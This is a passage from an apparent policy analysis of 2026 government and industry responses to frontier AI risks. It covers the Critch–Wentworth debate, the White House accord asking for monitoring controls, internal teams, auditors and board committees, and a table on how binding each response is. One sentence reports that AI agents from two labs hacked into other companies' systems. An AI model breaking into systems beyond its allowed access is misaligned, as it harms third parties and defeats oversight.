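Mythos was the kind of demonstration that Critch had recommended, though Wentworth doubted that such demonstrations would lead to a ban. In June, only two months after the launch, President Trump ordered a scheme for officials to examine advanced models before their public release, though the scheme was voluntary. Regulation of gain-of-function research, Wentworth's example, took more than a decade. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the June order as an apparent reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks.

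Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It runs to one page and asks each company for four things:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
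3. An outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure someone acts on them.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", isn't legally enforceable. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The accord allows for its measures to become law later. On the same day, Trump told government agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so American official documents now use the term for systems that aren't superintelligent.

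Some companies also acted on their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September, and other companies' leaders followed with pledges. OpenAI paused some of its own work. The American and Chinese governments began a dialogue about AI.

| Response in 2026 | Does it bind anyone? | Does it slow anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Examination of models before release | No, companies volunteer | Only a company that agrees to wait |
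| Export control directive | Yes | It cut off access to two finished models, which is different from stopping the training of new ones |
| Pledges after Amodei's essay | Only through the companies' reputations | Not unless the companies act on them |
| OpenAI's pauses | No, OpenAI can end them | OpenAI, for as long as they last |
| White House accord | No | Hardly, since it asks for checks and sets no limit on training |
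| US–China dialogue | No, talks alone commit neither side | No |

OpenAI's pauses and the export control directive had the most immediate effects, but neither is the kind of regulation Critch had in mind. A company that is several months ahead can stop for a few weeks without losing its lead. If it stops for longer, its rivals catch up, unless they have agreed to stop too. The directive shows that a government can act against a leading lab, but it applied to only two models from one company, and an industry-wide rule would face much more opposition.

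At a meeting with US officials on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Both sides repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. An auditor might catch a danger in a model that its developers had missed, but the auditor works for the company, and the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop the model's release.

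So far, Critch has been right that frightening capabilities would get officials involved, which happened sooner than the history of virology suggested, and Wentworth has been right that officials wouldn't ban the work. It is harder to say how much the demonstrations contributed, because the accord came after real break-ins. Critch had hoped that outsiders would act on a lab's evidence before anything went wrong. The American government also drew more than one lesson from what it saw. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its stated task is to coordinate the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".
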